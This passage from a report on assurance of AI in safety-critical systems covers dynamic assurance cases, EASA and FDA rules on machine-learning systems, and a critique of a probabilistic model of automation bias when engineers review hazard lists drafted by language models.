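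Each claim in the framework carries labels that software can read. A label may name the monitor that watches an assumption, the lowest acceptable confidence, or the effort needed to produce the evidence again. If a monitor detects a violation, or confidence in a claim falls below that minimum (0.95 in the paper's example), the claim reopens. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide whether each doubtful one needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. They start with the claims that matter most for safety or take the least effort to repair.

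The team has built only the part that applies before deployment, and illustrated it with a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. When the results of the team's probabilistic model checker change, a program automatically rewrites the matching part of the argument, which prevents clerical errors such as quoting an out-of-date figure. Engineers still have to link the results of the other model checker by hand. The program can't determine whether the new figure is good enough, or whether the change has created a hazard that no claim covers.

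Lee and colleagues propose that developers use one tool to build and update the case, an assurance body use another to check it, and a registry keep the approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed. For a system that relies on somebody else's model, the registry would be useful only if the supplier announced its updates.

### What regulators accept

#### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing rules for AI since before the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) described the state of these rules in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA sorts systems by the role of the person. At Level 1, AI helps people gather information or decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts itself under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. The RESCHU warnings would be at Level 1,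 and software that steers an aircraft away from a hazard would be at Level 2 or above.

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence about how developers chose their data, trained the model and checked it. This evidence has to cover data quality and representativeness, as well as the model's robustness and its performance on inputs it has not seen. EASA also expects monitoring after deployment and a realistic role for the operator, and warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

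Most of this is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07) that respond to the AI Act's requirements. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a further proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft of its next guidance paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

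Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, so a system trained this way does not necessarily keep learning in operation. EASA's 2024 guidance assumed a frozen model, and its September 2026 paper describes no route to approval for a system that keeps learning in flight.

#### The joint industry standard

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a common standard, called ARP6983 and ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Manufacturers have therefore had drafts to work from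 but no finished standard that a regulator could accept as proof of compliance.

#### US medical devices

The United States allows more for medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve future changes in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need one.

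The agency's December 2024 guidance on AI software lets a plan include updates that the software makes automatically. So of these three sets of rules, only the medical ones provide for learning in operation, and only within limits the manufacturer has described beforehand.

The idea would suit the RESCHU predictor. A plan might allow retraining on new recordings from the same type of aircraft, require a fresh test set each time, and rule out any version that misses more than 10% of overloads. It would not cover a switch from five aircraft to seven. With a plan, the team decides, before anyone is under pressure to release an update, which parts of the assurance case it will redo.

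### When AI writes the safety analysis

An assurance case depends on someone having listed the hazards. Engineers now use language models to draft these lists, and the drafts look professional. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that such a draft can make the analysis worse even when every item on it is correct, because an engineer who starts from it stops thinking about what is missing.

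Siddique models this with probabilities. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues in a design and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer instead reviews the AI's list, four things reduce the chance of finding an issue that the AI missed:

- The list influences what the engineer thinks of as a hazard (multiply by 0.8).
- Checking the listed items takes up most of the effort (0.3).
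- The engineer doubts findings that the AI did not make, and drops some of them (0.7).
- Managers see how fast the AI was and shorten the schedule (0.6).

The reviewer's chance of finding an issue the AI missed falls from 85% to 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 8.6%. Together, the AI and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, of the issues. That is 17 percentage points fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

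Siddique compares this with three other ways of working:

| Way of working | Issues found |
|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI does formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer finishes a first analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

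#### What the model supports

Siddique chose illustrative multipliers that are consistent with research on automation bias, and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The percentages therefore follow from assumptions rather than measurements.

The comparison is also uneven, because one row has three engineers. With a single engineer, Siddique's formula for separate work gives 84%, slightly below the engineer alone. With three engineers and no AI, it gives almost the same result as that row's 88%, so the gain comes from the extra people. The last row leaves out time pressure, although Siddique describes it as applying there too. If the engineer has 15% less time for the first analysis, that row's 90% falls to 81%.

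Siddique also miscalculates how good the AI must be for reviewing its draft to be no worse than working alone. The paper reports 74%, but its formula gives 84%, which makes the warning stronger.

Suppose an engineer finds 85% of hazards and an AI finds 65%. Whatever multipliers are chosen, reviewing the AI's draft is worse than working alone only if the engineer loses more than about a third of their ability to find what the AI missed. An experiment could measure that loss directly by giving some engineers an AI draft with known omissions and others a blank page, then counting how many of the omitted hazards each group finds.

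The data that Siddique cites concern related questions. In one study, 64% of a language model's answers about hazards contained something useful. In another, at most 37% of the scenarios that leading models generated for an industrial hazard study were valid. These figures describe the AI's drafts, not their effect on a reviewer. The closest evidence is a field experiment with 758 management consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for a task beyond its abilities. The effect on safety engineers could be smaller if they are more sceptical than consultants, or larger if they are under more pressure to finish.

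#### Using AI to look for gaps

Until somebody runs the experiment, asking people to write the first list is an easy precaution. The RESCHU designers could write down the hazards they know of, such as a failed eye tracker or a tired operator, and only then ask a language model what they have missed. The model would supply what Assurance 2.0 calls defeaters. Refuting a bad suggestion takes a few minutes, whereas a hazard missing from a draft may lead to the loss of an aircraft.

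AI can also help where separate software checks the result. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan et al., 2024) uses a logic program to look for faults such as inconsistencies in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that language models could translate the claims into the standard vocabulary these checks need. The checker could find a contradiction between two claims, but it cannot find a hazard that is missing from both.

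EASA's general rule is that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, people must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk before they rely on its output. If a tool drafts a hazard list, a reviewer who checks it item by item verifies only the listed hazards. To verify that the list is complete, the reviewer would have to write another one without seeing the first.
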